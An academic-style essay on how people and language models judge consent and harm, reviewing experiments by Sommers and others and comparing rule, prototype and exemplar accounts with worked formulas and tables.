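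People might rate consent highly after a lie only because they take "consent" to mean saying yes. Sommers therefore checked whether the agreement made any moral difference to them. In one scenario, Sophia is about to have surgery on her left ankle, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her right foot at the same time. She tells him she will refuse if her insurance doesn't cover it, and he knows that it doesn't. In one version he tells her the truth, she says no, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other he lies, she says yes, and he operates.

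The average consent rating was 8 when Sophia refused and 42 when she agreed because of the lie. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment if he got her agreement by lying than if he operated despite her refusal (5.0 against 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). Responses followed the same pattern in a similar scenario, in which a man lied to his girlfriend about having taken a Zika test. Sommers concludes that people give real moral weight to agreement based on a lie.

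That conclusion seems right, but a rating of 42 is below the midpoint. When participants voted as jurors, 60 per cent said that the surgeon who lied had committed battery, which Sommers had defined for them as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. That was not significantly fewer than the 69 per cent who said so when Sophia had refused. So in this scenario Sophia's agreement still counted somewhat despite the lie, but most people did not treat it as full authorisation. The rating was also much lower than the 67 for the ankle patient, whose surgeon told the same lie, and the reason is unclear. The questions about punishment may have made participants stricter, or the two groups may have differed.

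Sommers then compared a lie with a threat. Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin either after he lies to her about being married or after he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. People in a pilot study had rated the two acts as almost equally wrong (92 and 91), so the gap is unlikely to reflect how badly Kevin behaved. In their comments, participants often wrote that Ann still had a choice when Kevin lied, but that the threat forced her.

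A follow-up study added a version in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the sex was consensual averaged 5.5 for the lie, 3.9 for the drinks and 3.2 for the threat. The 3.9 is almost exactly the midpoint, although Sommers describes people as thinking that incapacity invalidates consent. Getting Ann drunk clearly made a difference, but not the all-or-nothing difference it should make if capacity were a necessary condition for consent.

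### Lies about what the act is

Most people think some lies invalidate consent. Sommers asked 152 people to rate consent in three sexual encounters that involved deception. The average rating was 79 when a man lied about being married, 46 when he lied about having HIV, and 26 when he pretended to be his twin brother, who was the woman's boyfriend.

The twin scenario is a problem for one natural explanation of the earlier results, that consent is wholehearted wanting. A woman who believes a lie may want to go ahead, whereas a woman who gives in to a threat does not. But the woman in the twin scenario also wants to go ahead, and most people still thought she had not consented.

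Another explanation is that a lie defeats consent if it is about something that matters a great deal to the person. The alternative is that the lie must be about what the act is. Courts make a similar distinction between *fraud in the factum*, which is about the act, and *fraud in the inducement*, which is about the reasons for agreeing to it. Critics complain there is no principled way to tell the two apart.

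To separate these explanations, Sommers wrote three scenarios in which the lie about the act mattered less to the person than the other lie. In the first, Brett volunteers as a practice patient because he wants to help medical students learn. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything new, or says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines Brett's ears instead. The second is about a tattoo. In the third, a man buys something only for the reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies either about the points or about which item he is buying.

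Each of the 604 participants read one version of one scenario. In Brett's scenario, the professor lied about either the students' learning or the body part. On average, people who read the first version thought the learning mattered more to Brett than people who read the second thought the body part did. Yet participants gave lower ratings of consent when the professor lied about the body part, and the other two scenarios showed the same pattern. The type of lie explained about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, so people still differed a lot for other reasons.

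This explanation risks being circular. If the only evidence that a lie is about the essence of an act is that the lie defeats consent, no result could count against the explanation. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore looked for a measure of essence that does not mention consent. She borrowed two linguistic tests that cognitive scientists use to study how people represent actions, the "by" test and the "basically doing" test. The word "by" puts descriptions of an action in order. Someone can light a room by flipping a switch, but she can't flip the switch by lighting the room.

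The "by" test predicted people's judgements of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. The first result makes the explanation less circular, because the "by" measure was taken without asking about consent. But the second result is evidence against the explanation for anyone who thinks "basically doing" better captures the essence of an act. The two tests may measure different things, in which case "essence" is too vague a word for what affects people's judgements.

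### Having a capacity and using it

The capacity condition could mean that a person must be able to make a considered decision, or that she must actually make one. A competent adult who agrees to surgery on a whim meets the first requirement but not the second. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested which requirement matters to people.

In their first study, 364 people each read one of nine vignettes about surgery, sex or a police search. In the surgery vignettes, a doctor offers Marvin an elective ankle operation and explains the risks, and Marvin says yes. In one version he is an adult capable of weighing up the choice, and he thinks it through carefully. In another he is just as capable but doesn't think about it at all. In the third he is incapable of weighing up the choice.

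"Valid consent" is a technical term, so Demaree-Cotton and Sommers used three plainer statements. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the doctor had Marvin's permission, that operating now would mean acting without his consent, and that his "yes" didn't count as consent. The last two were reverse-scored, and the average of all three was the measure of valid consent. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, who later gave the same vignettes to language models, report these results across the three domains:

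| Version | Average rating of valid consent |
|---|---|
| Able, and thinks it through | 5.98 |
| Able, but doesn't think | 6.38 |
| Not able, and doesn't think | 4.78 |

Thoughtless agreement was rated at least as highly as careful agreement. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that it was rated slightly higher, though the difference narrowly missed significance when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data. The last two versions differ mainly in whether the person has the capacity, and the rating was 1.6 points lower when the person lacked it.

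Later studies supported this result. Specific incapacities lowered the ratings, but failing to use the same abilities did not, even when the person made an irrational choice that went against her own values. Capacity also affected what people thought about the rights and duties of third parties, even when the act was morally wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that people have a single concept of valid consent for all these areas of life, and that it depends on having capacity but not on using it.

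Capacity consistently affected the ratings, but less than the definition predicts. The person who could not weigh up the choice still scored 4.78, above the midpoint of 4. If capacity were strictly necessary, and people accepted that he lacked it, his rating should have been close to 1.

### A different definition, or a prototype?

These results show that the textbook definition does not describe how most people judge consent, but they don't show that people use a prototype, because people might apply a different definition. The table shows, in separate columns, whether the textbook definition and three simpler ones imply that there was consent. The last column gives the average rating from 0 to 100.

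| Case | Textbook | She agreed | She wanted it at the time | She agreed freely, knowing what the act was | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia refuses, and the surgeon operates | no | no | no | no | 8 |
| A man poses as his twin brother | no | yes | yes | no | 26 |
| Kevin threatens to reveal Ann's secret | no | yes | no | no | 31 |
| The surgeon lies to Sophia about insurance | no | yes | yes | yes | 42 |
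| Kevin lies to Ann about being married | no | yes | yes | yes | 76 |

The definition in the fifth column fits the ratings best. It fits poorly only for Sophia's insurance, where it implies consent but the average rating is slightly below the midpoint. Adding a clause about being able to decide for oneself would bring it close to Sommers's summary of what people think. Like the textbook definition, it has necessary conditions, but it requires less information for consent.

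A prototype could fit these cases too, with large weights on agreement, freedom and knowing what the act is, and a small weight on other information. But the weights would have to come from the same ratings they are meant to explain, so a good fit would be no evidence for the prototype over the definition. The two differ when several minor things go wrong at once. If Kevin lies about being married and Ann is also slightly drunk, the two small losses could together put the case below a prototype's cutoff, even if neither would be enough by itself. Under a definition that leaves out marital status, the lie wouldn't change the verdict. Sommers's scenarios mostly remove one condition at a time, so they can't settle whether people use a prototype or a definition.

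The findings about careful thought are some evidence that people's prototype of consent isn't something like a patient calmly weighing up the risks before signing a form. If it were, Marvin's consent should have scored higher when he thought about it. Perhaps people's prototype is closer to an everyday "sure, go ahead", which rarely involves much thought. They might also consider the careful patient a better *example* of consent without thinking that the careless one consented any less, just as they consider 8 a better example of an even number than 34 without thinking that 34 is any less even. Neither team asked about typicality, so their results don't settle this.

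When the surgeon lied to Sophia, the ratings had an average of 42 and a standard deviation of 43, close to the maximum of 49 possible with that average. Much as in the HIV scenario, people seem to have split into those who saw consent and those who didn't. Each person might have applied a strict definition, with or without a condition about costs, and the average would still have been in the middle.

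Ratings varied less for the vignettes about someone who lacked capacity, with a standard deviation of 1.4 out of a possible 2.9. So the lie about insurance seems to have divided people, while a lack of capacity seems to have led most of them to give intermediate ratings. Capacity therefore looks more like a graded condition. However, each rating is an average of three answers, so someone who firmly believed that the doctor had Marvin's permission, but just as firmly believed that Marvin's "yes" didn't count as consent, would also have ended up in the middle.

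### One concept of consent or two

Such a person might have two concepts of consent. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes *factual* consent, a willingness to go along with what someone proposes, from *legal* consent, which makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. He uses the distinction to explain a 1992 Texas case in which a man attacked a woman at knifepoint and she agreed to sex if he wore a condom. The grand jury declined to indict him for rape, apparently because some jurors thought she had consented. On Westen's reading, she had consented factually, since she preferred this to being stabbed, but not legally, and the jurors confused the two.

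Participants in the studies on lying might have made the same mistake. Sommers argues that they didn't, because Ann also goes along with Kevin's proposal under the threat, and few people thought she had consented in that version. This shows that participants did not use the factual sense throughout. But each participant read only one version, so those who read about the lie could have taken "consent" to mean "she said yes", while those who read about the threat took it to mean "it was up to her". The milder punishment for Sophia's surgeon is evidence against this, because people who took her "yes" only as a fact about what she said would have no obvious reason to be more lenient.

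In a philosophical proposal, Renzo (2022) distinguishes "ideal" from "defective" consent and thinks that the two rest on different interests in autonomy. If ordinary people make a similar distinction, Ann's agreement with Kevin, who lied to her, could clearly be defective consent and clearly not be ideal consent. A participant who saw it this way but had only one slider might choose 60. A researcher could mistake that rating for evidence of a graded concept when it came from two concepts with sharp boundaries. Separate questions about whether Ann agreed, whether Kevin had her permission and whether he wronged her by going ahead would make the two concepts easier to detect.

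### Four language models on capacity

Almeida and colleagues gave the vignettes of Demaree-Cotton and Sommers to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and collected 200 responses from each. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers about sexual consent, so the researchers left it out. Discarding invalid answers from the other models left 199 responses for GPT-4, 145 for Llama 2 and 122 for Gemini Pro. All four models date from 2023 and their developers have since replaced them, so the results may not hold for current models.

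The table shows average ratings of valid consent on a scale from 1 to 7. The last row gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's ratings across the nine vignettes.

| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5.90 | 6.12 | 3.44 | 2.68 |
| Surgery | 5.80 | 6.05 | 4.58 | 2.03 |
| Police search | 5.23 | 6.47 | 4.66 | 1.85 |
| Correlation with people | – | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

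None of the correlations was statistically significant. But with only nine vignettes, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so GPT-4 may still have followed the human pattern fairly well.

Capacity affected the models' ratings differently from people's. All three models gave lower ratings when a person who was able to think the decision through didn't do so than when she did, whereas people rated the first case at least as high as the second. GPT-4's rating was about 0.7 points lower still when the person was unable to think it through. The other two models' ratings didn't differ significantly between someone who couldn't think it through and someone who could but didn't. Almeida and colleagues point out that the models' pattern may seem more intuitive than people's. It is also closer to the textbook definition, if that definition is read as requiring a person to actually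 make a considered decision.

GPT-4's gradual decline fits what one would expect if careful thought and capacity were both weighted features. But its average stayed well above the midpoint in every condition, so neither was necessary. Almeida and colleagues suggest that it may have given too much weight to the person's explicit yes. Llama 2 had the opposite problem. Its overall average was 2.2, and it tended to answer that there was no valid consent even when a fully capable adult had thought carefully, an answer that no sensible definition of consent implies.

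Differences between domains are another reason not to read too much into the averages. Gemini Pro's rating was more than a point lower for sex than for surgery, although the vignettes manipulated capacity in the same way. Its developers may have trained it to be cautious about sex, in which case part of its rating reflected the topic rather than the conditions for consent.

Almeida and colleagues also checked whether the three statements about consent measured the same thing. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to several questions rise and fall together. It was 0.74 for people, 0.63 for GPT-4, 0.53 for Gemini Pro and 0.23 for Llama 2. Without the statement about permission, GPT-4's figure rose to 0.76. GPT-4 may therefore have treated permission as different from consent, which would fit the idea of two concepts. But the permission statement was also the only one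 worded positively, so the wording might have caused the difference instead.

These vignettes were about capacity, so they don't test whether the models would count agreement based on a lie as consent. Testing this would be revealing, because a model can easily state that consent must be informed. If it then judged that Ellen had consented to sleep with Frank, its judgement would contradict its definition but match most people's judgements.

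### Models that give the same answer every time

The consent study was one of eight in which Almeida and colleagues compared the models with people. The models often reproduced effects that psychologists had found in people, but tended to exaggerate them. One study used a well-known story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it will affect the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82 per cent of people say that he harmed it intentionally, but only 23 per cent say that he helped it intentionally when the programme is beneficial. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered every time that the harm was intentional, and never answered that the benefit was.

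In the chairman study, the models could have produced their answers by choosing whatever most people say, so a model that gives the same verdict 50 times isn't necessarily applying a strict rule. A hundred responses from one model are closer to one person answering the same question a hundred times than to a hundred people answering it once, because different people may have different concepts or notice different details. Researchers call the tendency to give nearly identical answers to questions that divide people the *correct answer effect*, and it is especially likely to mislead them about borderline cases. Almeida and colleagues had already raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because its answers varied so little.

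Low variation also makes effects look larger, because a common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, divides by the standard deviation:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

In a study of how people judge a risky act once they know how it turned out, the standard deviation of the ratings averaged 1.62 for people and 0.88 for the models. That difference alone would raise the largest human d from 0.83 to about 1.5. The models' significant effects reached 5.97, so their mean ratings must also have differed more between conditions than people's did.

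One exception was judgements about whether someone had broken a rule, where the models' answers varied almost as much as people's (the average standard deviations were 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people). Another was the consent study, where GPT-4's answers varied somewhat more than people's and were less sensitive to capacity. How much a model's answers vary on one concept is therefore a poor guide to how much they will vary on another. Before a researcher draws conclusions from a model's uniform verdicts about harm or consent, it would help to know how uniform its answers are on questions where people are known to disagree.

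## Tests that separate a rule from a prototype

Testing which changes to a case change the verdict is more informative than checking whether answers vary, because a definition or a prototype could produce either uniform or varied answers. Definitions and prototypes agree about most cases, so a researcher first has to work out where they disagree.

### The three accounts as formulas

Each account can start from the same list of features. For each feature, x is again 1 if a case has it and 0 if it doesn't.

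A rule with k conditions is a product, like the definition of valid consent:

a case belongs if x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ = 1

The definition of harm as leaving someone worse off has only one condition, so a case is a harm if x₁ = 1, whatever else is true of it.

A prototype compares a weighted sum with a cutoff:

a case belongs if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > c

The best-known exemplar model is the generalized context model, which Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out in three steps. The first is to measure the distance d between the new case and each stored case, by adding up their differences on every feature. The second turns each distance into a similarity:

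s = e^(−d)

The third compares the categories:

chance of answering "harm" = (total similarity to stored harms) ÷ (total similarity to all stored cases)

A stored case counts more if the person has met it more often. In the simplest version, every mismatched feature adds the same amount to the distance, so it multiplies the similarity by the same fraction. If that fraction is 0.2, a stored case with one mismatch has a similarity of 0.2, and one with three mismatches has a similarity of 0.008. One close match can therefore outweigh many loose ones.

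### A bank error and an operation

Suppose a bank's computer error costs a customer some of her savings, and she never notices. Suppose also that a patient agrees to surgery that leaves her better off. The table shows scores for both cases, calculated with invented weights.

| Feature | Weight | Bank error | Agreed surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves someone worse off | 0.35 | yes | no |
| Physical injury | 0.25 | no | yes |
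| Intended | 0.20 | no | yes |
| Direct contact | 0.10 | no | yes |
| No consent | 0.10 | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Under the rule "worse off", only the bank error is a harm. The surgery scores higher under the prototype, and with a cutoff of 0.5, only the surgery counts as a harm.

The exemplar model's output depends on which cases are in memory. Suppose memory holds three harms and two harmless acts, and each mismatch again multiplies similarity by 0.2.

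| Stored case | Category | Mismatches with the bank error | Mismatches with the surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch from a stranger | harm | 3 | 2 |
| Food poisoning from a careless kitchen | harm | 1 | 4 |
| Wallet stolen from a coat | harm | 1 | 4 |
| Birthday present | not a harm | 3 | 2 |
| Vaccination | not a harm | 5 | 0 |

The exemplar model has a 98 per cent chance of answering "harm" for the bank error and a 4 per cent chance for the surgery. These results nearly match the rule's, although the model contains no rule. The low figure for the surgery depends almost entirely on the stored example of the vaccination, which has the same five features. Without that example, the figure rises to 52 per cent.

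Surgery is a weaker test than it looks because a language model has been trained on descriptions of many operations and could classify a new one correctly by its resemblance to them. An invented treatment would be a better test. For example, a healer might crack a patient's rib, with her agreement, to cure a fever that would otherwise kill her.

### Eight stories about lying

Two cases are too few to show which features matter. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay faced the same problem with the word "lie", and their method is a good one to copy for harm. In *Prototype semantics* (1981), they proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and she intends to deceive someone. They wrote eight stories, one for each possible combination of these elements, and asked people to judge them.

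Suppose a lie is by definition a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Then two of the eight stories contain lies, six do not, and no story in either group is more of a lie than the others in that group. If "lie" has a prototype instead, the stories should be lies to different degrees, from the one with all three elements down to the one with none.

To find out which elements matter most, Coleman and Kay compared pairs of stories in which each story had one element that the other lacked and the third element was the same in both. For example, a speaker in one story believes that her statement is false but doesn't want to deceive anyone, while a speaker in another believes that hers is true but wants to deceive. If both statements are false, any difference in people's judgements should come from belief and intention. The eight stories contain six such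 pairs. Coleman and Kay consistently found that belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then actual falsity. According to hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English, people disagree about where lies end but largely agree about what a typical lie is and how far a story departs from it.

Later experimenters have questioned the low rank of falsity. When participants could say that a speaker had tried to lie without saying that she had lied, they mostly did not classify true statements as lies. An element can thus seem optional because the available answers don't let people say what they think. A study of harm should let participants answer that an act was an attempt to harm someone, or put her at risk, without calling it a harm.

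A ladder of average judgements could also come from people who have no prototype at all. Suppose half of them define a lie as saying what one believes to be false, 30 per cent as trying to deceive, and 20 per cent as saying something false. Then:

share who answer "lie" = 0.5 × (believed false) + 0.3 × (meant to deceive) + 0.2 × (actually false)

This is the same formula as the prototype's score, although everyone is applying a strict definition, so the averages can't separate the two explanations. Individual answers can, because anyone who used one of these definitions would say "lie" to exactly four of the eight stories, the ones that contain the element her definition requires.

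The same could happen with a language model that switches between definitions from one conversation to the next. To check, a researcher could ask for all the verdicts in a single conversation, repeat this many times, and look for a definition that fits each set of answers. However, the model's earlier answers in a conversation might make its later ones more consistent with them.

### Thirty-two stories about harm

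The five features in the harm example have 32 combinations, so a full version of Coleman and Kay's design would need 32 stories. These stories form 80 minimal pairs, 16 for each feature. The table shows how many pairs should contain stories with different verdicts if the concept is the rule "worse off", and how many if it is the prototype with the weights above.

| Feature that changes | Verdict changes under the rule | Verdict changes under the prototype |
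|---|---|---|
| Worse off | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Physical injury | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Intended | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Direct contact | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| No consent | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The rule's verdict depends on one feature alone, whereas any feature can change the prototype's verdict, depending on the values of the others. For instance, whether an act was intended changes the prototype's verdict when the other features leave the score just below the cutoff, but not when they already put it far above.

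The rule and the prototype classify only six of the 32 stories differently. A model could therefore use only the prototype and still agree with the rule on 81 per cent of them. The six include the bank error and the agreed surgery. Another is an investment that loses a client money, though she agreed to it and her adviser recommended it in good faith. It leaves her worse off but has no other feature on the list, so it scores only 0.35. By contrast, surgery performed against a patient's will that leaves her better off scores 0.65. Most people would probably say that the surgeon wronged her, but whether he harmed her on balance is less obvious.

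If the verdicts changed only with physical injury, the model might be applying a different rule, such as "any damage to the body". The design can detect such a rule if the rule's conditions are among the features. It is less useful if the model's definition depends on something the researcher left out, such as whether the act violated someone's rights, because a strict definition could then look like a set of unsystematic exceptions.

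Some of the stories will also sound odd, such as one about an intended physical injury that involves no direct contact or consent but leaves the victim better off. The model's answer to such a strange story might reveal little about ordinary harms. Coleman and Kay did not have this problem, because all eight combinations of their elements could plausibly occur.

### When a prototype copies a rule

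A model that matches the rule perfectly could still be using a prototype. Suppose that in the prototype "worse off" has a weight of 0.6, the other four features share the remaining 0.4, and the cutoff is 0.5. Any story that leaves someone worse off then scores at least 0.6, and any other story scores at most 0.4, so the prototype and the rule give the same verdict on all 32 stories.

A prototype matches a definition with one condition whenever the weight of one feature exceeds the cutoff and all the other weights together do not. A prototype can also match a definition with several conditions. If capacity, information and voluntariness each have a weight of one third and the cutoff is 0.9, an agreement counts as valid consent only if all three conditions hold.

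Yes-or-no verdicts are therefore better at ruling out definitions than at ruling out prototypes. If a model classifies the bank error as harmless even though it left the customer worse off, its verdicts don't consistently follow the rule "worse off". If its verdicts always follow that rule, a researcher can reject prototypes that spread weight over many features, but not one that puts most of the weight on being worse off.

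A weighted sum can't reproduce every rule. For example, someone breaks a promise if she promised to do something and doesn't do it, or if she promised not to do it and does. Suppose the first feature is that she promised to do it, rather than not to, and the second is that she does it. If only one feature is present, the promise is broken, so each weight must exceed the cutoff. If both are present, the promise is kept, so the sum of the weights must not exceed the cutoff. If neither is present, the promise is also kept, so the cutoff can't be negative. No weights meet all these requirements. It isn't clear that harm ever works like this. If it does, those cases would be a much better test than any number of examples involving punches and presents.

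Ratings can add some information when the verdicts match. If the four minor features each have a weight of 0.1, a punch scores 1.0, the bank error 0.7 and the failed investment 0.6. The prototype predicts that the three will differ in typicality, although all are harms. However, a model with a definition and a separate prototype could give the same ratings, just as people rate some even numbers as more typical than others even though they know the definition.

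How consistent the verdicts are across repeated trials might be more informative. If the concept is a prototype whose cutoff varies from one occasion to the next, the failed investment should sometimes fall below the cutoff, and the punch almost never should. If the concept is a rule, both verdicts should be equally consistent, provided it is equally clear in both cases that someone ended up worse off.

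### A rule applied to uncertain facts

That proviso matters because a strict rule can produce graded answers when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a model defines harm as leaving someone worse off and has to judge the flatmate's diary. The description doesn't settle whether she will be worse off, so the model has to guess. In general:

chance of "yes" = p × (chance of "yes" if she is worse off) + (1 − p) × (chance of "yes" if she is not)

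where p is how likely the model takes it to be that she is worse off. Under the rule, the first chance in brackets is 1 and the second is 0, so the chance of "yes" is simply p.

A researcher can test this explanation by stating the missing facts. In one version, the man forgets what he read and the flatmate's life is unaffected. In another, he repeats a secret from the diary and she loses her job. If the probability of "yes" falls close to 0 in the first version and rises close to 1 in the second, the original gradient probably came from uncertainty. If it stays at 0.5 in the first version, something else must be responsible, such as the resemblance between reading a diary and other betrayals.

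The model may also count the loss of privacy as leaving the flatmate worse off, so the researcher should ask separately whether she is worse off. If the model confidently answers no but is undecided about whether she was harmed, it is not applying the rule straightforwardly.

A story that includes the phrase "this leaves her worse off" repeats the definition, and a model might answer "harm" because the phrase often occurs in discussions of harm. It is safer to state facts that imply she is worse off, such as the lost job. Each of the 32 stories should also make clear which of the five features are present and which are absent. If the story about the bank doesn't mention that the error was an accident, a model may treat the error as fraud and rate a different case from the one the researcher intended.

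### Stored cases that look like a prototype

The tests so far mostly separate rules from similarity. Separating a prototype from a set of stored cases is harder, because stored cases can also produce the effects that seem most characteristic of prototypes.

Nosofsky demonstrated this with an experiment in which Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth taught participants to assign descriptions of imaginary people to two clubs, based on age, education and marital status. The typical member of each club never appeared during training, but participants later classified these two descriptions more confidently than almost any they had studied. They were more confident, though, that they had seen some of the frequently repeated descriptions before than that they had seen the typical ones. Other psychologists had concluded that people store both individual cases and something more abstract.

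Nosofsky showed that stored cases were enough to explain both results. His model had a single adjustable number, the distance that each mismatch adds. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's classification ratings and 0.94 with their recognition ratings. The model predicted the correct club 86.5 per cent of the time for the typical member of the second club, which was never among the stored cases, and 78 per cent of the time for that club's frequently repeated members.

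The typical member is easy to classify because it is fairly similar to many stored cases. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that a particular stored case, by contrast, may be highly similar only to itself. So a language model may confidently classify a typical harm it has never read about without having a summary of what harms are like.

A prototype and stored cases sometimes make opposite predictions. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example by Medin and Schaffer, in which people learned two categories of geometric shapes. Each shape had four features, such as size and colour, and the typical value of every feature in category A was 1. Category A included item 4, with the values 1110, and item 7, with the values 1010.

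Item 4 has all of item 7's typical features plus one more, so its prototype score is at least as high whatever the weights. But item 7 differs by one feature from two other members of category A and none of category B, while item 4 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the generalized context model, an exemplar model, classifies item 7 correctly about 92 per cent of the time and item 4 about 76 per cent. People were more accurate with item 7, as the exemplar model predicts.

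It would be difficult to repeat this with harm, because a researcher can't choose which cases a language model is trained on. One alternative is to invent a category, describe nine acts in the prompt with their category labels, and test the model on the critical pair. This would show how the model uses examples in a prompt. But its verdicts about harm come from training on a huge amount of text, and it might use what it learned in training differently from examples in a prompt.

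### Mimicry in trained systems

Researchers can try to examine a language model's internal representations as well as its answers. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of objects and asked for the matching words. With 24 example pairs of descriptions and words in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the exact word for about 89 per cent of new descriptions. The researchers then tried to sort the objects into categories, such as animals and food, using only the model's representations of the descriptions.

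A prototype method was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent when it used an older kind of word embedding. But an exemplar method did about as well as the prototype method, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the representations support categorisation under both the prototype and exemplar views.

However, both methods are the researchers' tools, and their success shows only that members of a category lie close together in the model's representations, not how the model reaches a verdict when asked a question. Xu and colleagues note that models do not necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. The categories were also mostly of concrete objects. Harms may not cluster as neatly, since a punch and a bank error have little in common apart from their effect on someone's life.

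A system can also look different at different stages of learning. MacLellan and colleagues studied Cobweb, a program (not a language model) that sorts cases into a branching tree. The tree stores individual cases at the ends of its branches and summaries of similar cases further up, so Cobweb can behave like either an exemplar model or a prototype model.

Cobweb was tested on a task in which people had learned two categories of six-letter nonsense words. Each category had a prototype, five words that differed from the prototype by one letter, and an exception that shared only one letter with it. People at first put the exceptions in the wrong category, and began to classify them correctly about halfway through 560 trials. Cobweb showed a similar change from prototype-like to exemplar-like behaviour, but this depended on a setting that controls how much evidence it takes to move the program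 away from its starting assumptions. When the setting was low, Cobweb classified even the exceptions correctly from the first stage of testing.

Researchers disagree about the usual direction of the change in people. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) describe it as a move from exemplars to prototypes. The early mistakes on exceptions in the nonsense-word task better fit a move from prototypes to exemplars.

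Surgery may be an exception of this kind for harm. If a model had a prototype of harm and had learned surgery as a special case, it might classify an appendix operation correctly but call the healer's cracked rib a harm.

The order in which a model learns things is not a reliable guide to its structure either. Jian and Manning (2026) had tracked GPT-2 as it learned about verbs. Differences between classes of verb, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, appeared about 50 training steps before differences between verbs within a class. They took this as evidence that the model learned something abstract first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulations of learners that only memorise. Each learner kept separate counts for every verb and estimated how likely a given word was to follow it:

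estimate = (times the word followed the verb + k) ÷ (observations of the verb + k × 1,000)

The 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary, and k controls how strongly the learner reacts to each observation. If a word has followed a verb in five of ten observations, the estimate is about 0.25 when k is 0.01 but only 0.006 when k is 1. When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 98 or 99 per cent of simulations. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70 per cent, although the learner had no representation of a class.

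A cautious learner passes the test for differences between classes before the test for differences within a class, mainly because the two tests have different standards. Verbs pass the first test once they are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the differences are. To pass the second, they have to be at least a fixed distance apart, and a cautious learner's estimates all stay close together at first.

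Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that the distinction between abstract and item-specific knowledge may not be well defined for language models. Part of what a model learns about "give" is what the verb has in common with "sell", so there may be no point where knowledge of the verb ends and knowledge of its class begins. If the same is true of harm, it may be a mistake to ask whether a model has stored a summary or a set of cases, though one could still ask which changes to a case alter the model's verdicts.

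### Small changes of wording, large changes of meaning

All of these tests assume that a model responds to what a story means. A model that responds mainly to the wording may give almost the same rating to two stories that differ in one important word. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with moral judgements. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and GPT-3.5's. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of those scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words, sometimes by altering a single letter.

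They analysed ratings from 374 people recruited in the United States, each of whom saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models did the same task: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The table gives average ratings for five of the scenarios.

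| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip → a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |
| Shaking a baby until it has brain damage → a doll until it breaks | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
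| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlation between the original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama, 0.83 for Centaur, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, which ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order despite their new meanings. After a correction for multiple tests, the correlations for Llama and Centaur did not differ significantly from people's, but a separate analysis found that rewording affected these two models differently from people.

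Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only about 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Close agreement with people on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a model would agree with them on unfamiliar ones.

Neither a rule nor a prototype explains why GPT-4o-mini rated the doll nearly as bad as the baby. A broken doll leaves no one brain-damaged and has fewer of the features that typical harms share. The rating looks more like a match with familiar text about people who shake babies. That would be a kind of exemplar model in which similarity depends on the words rather than on what happened.

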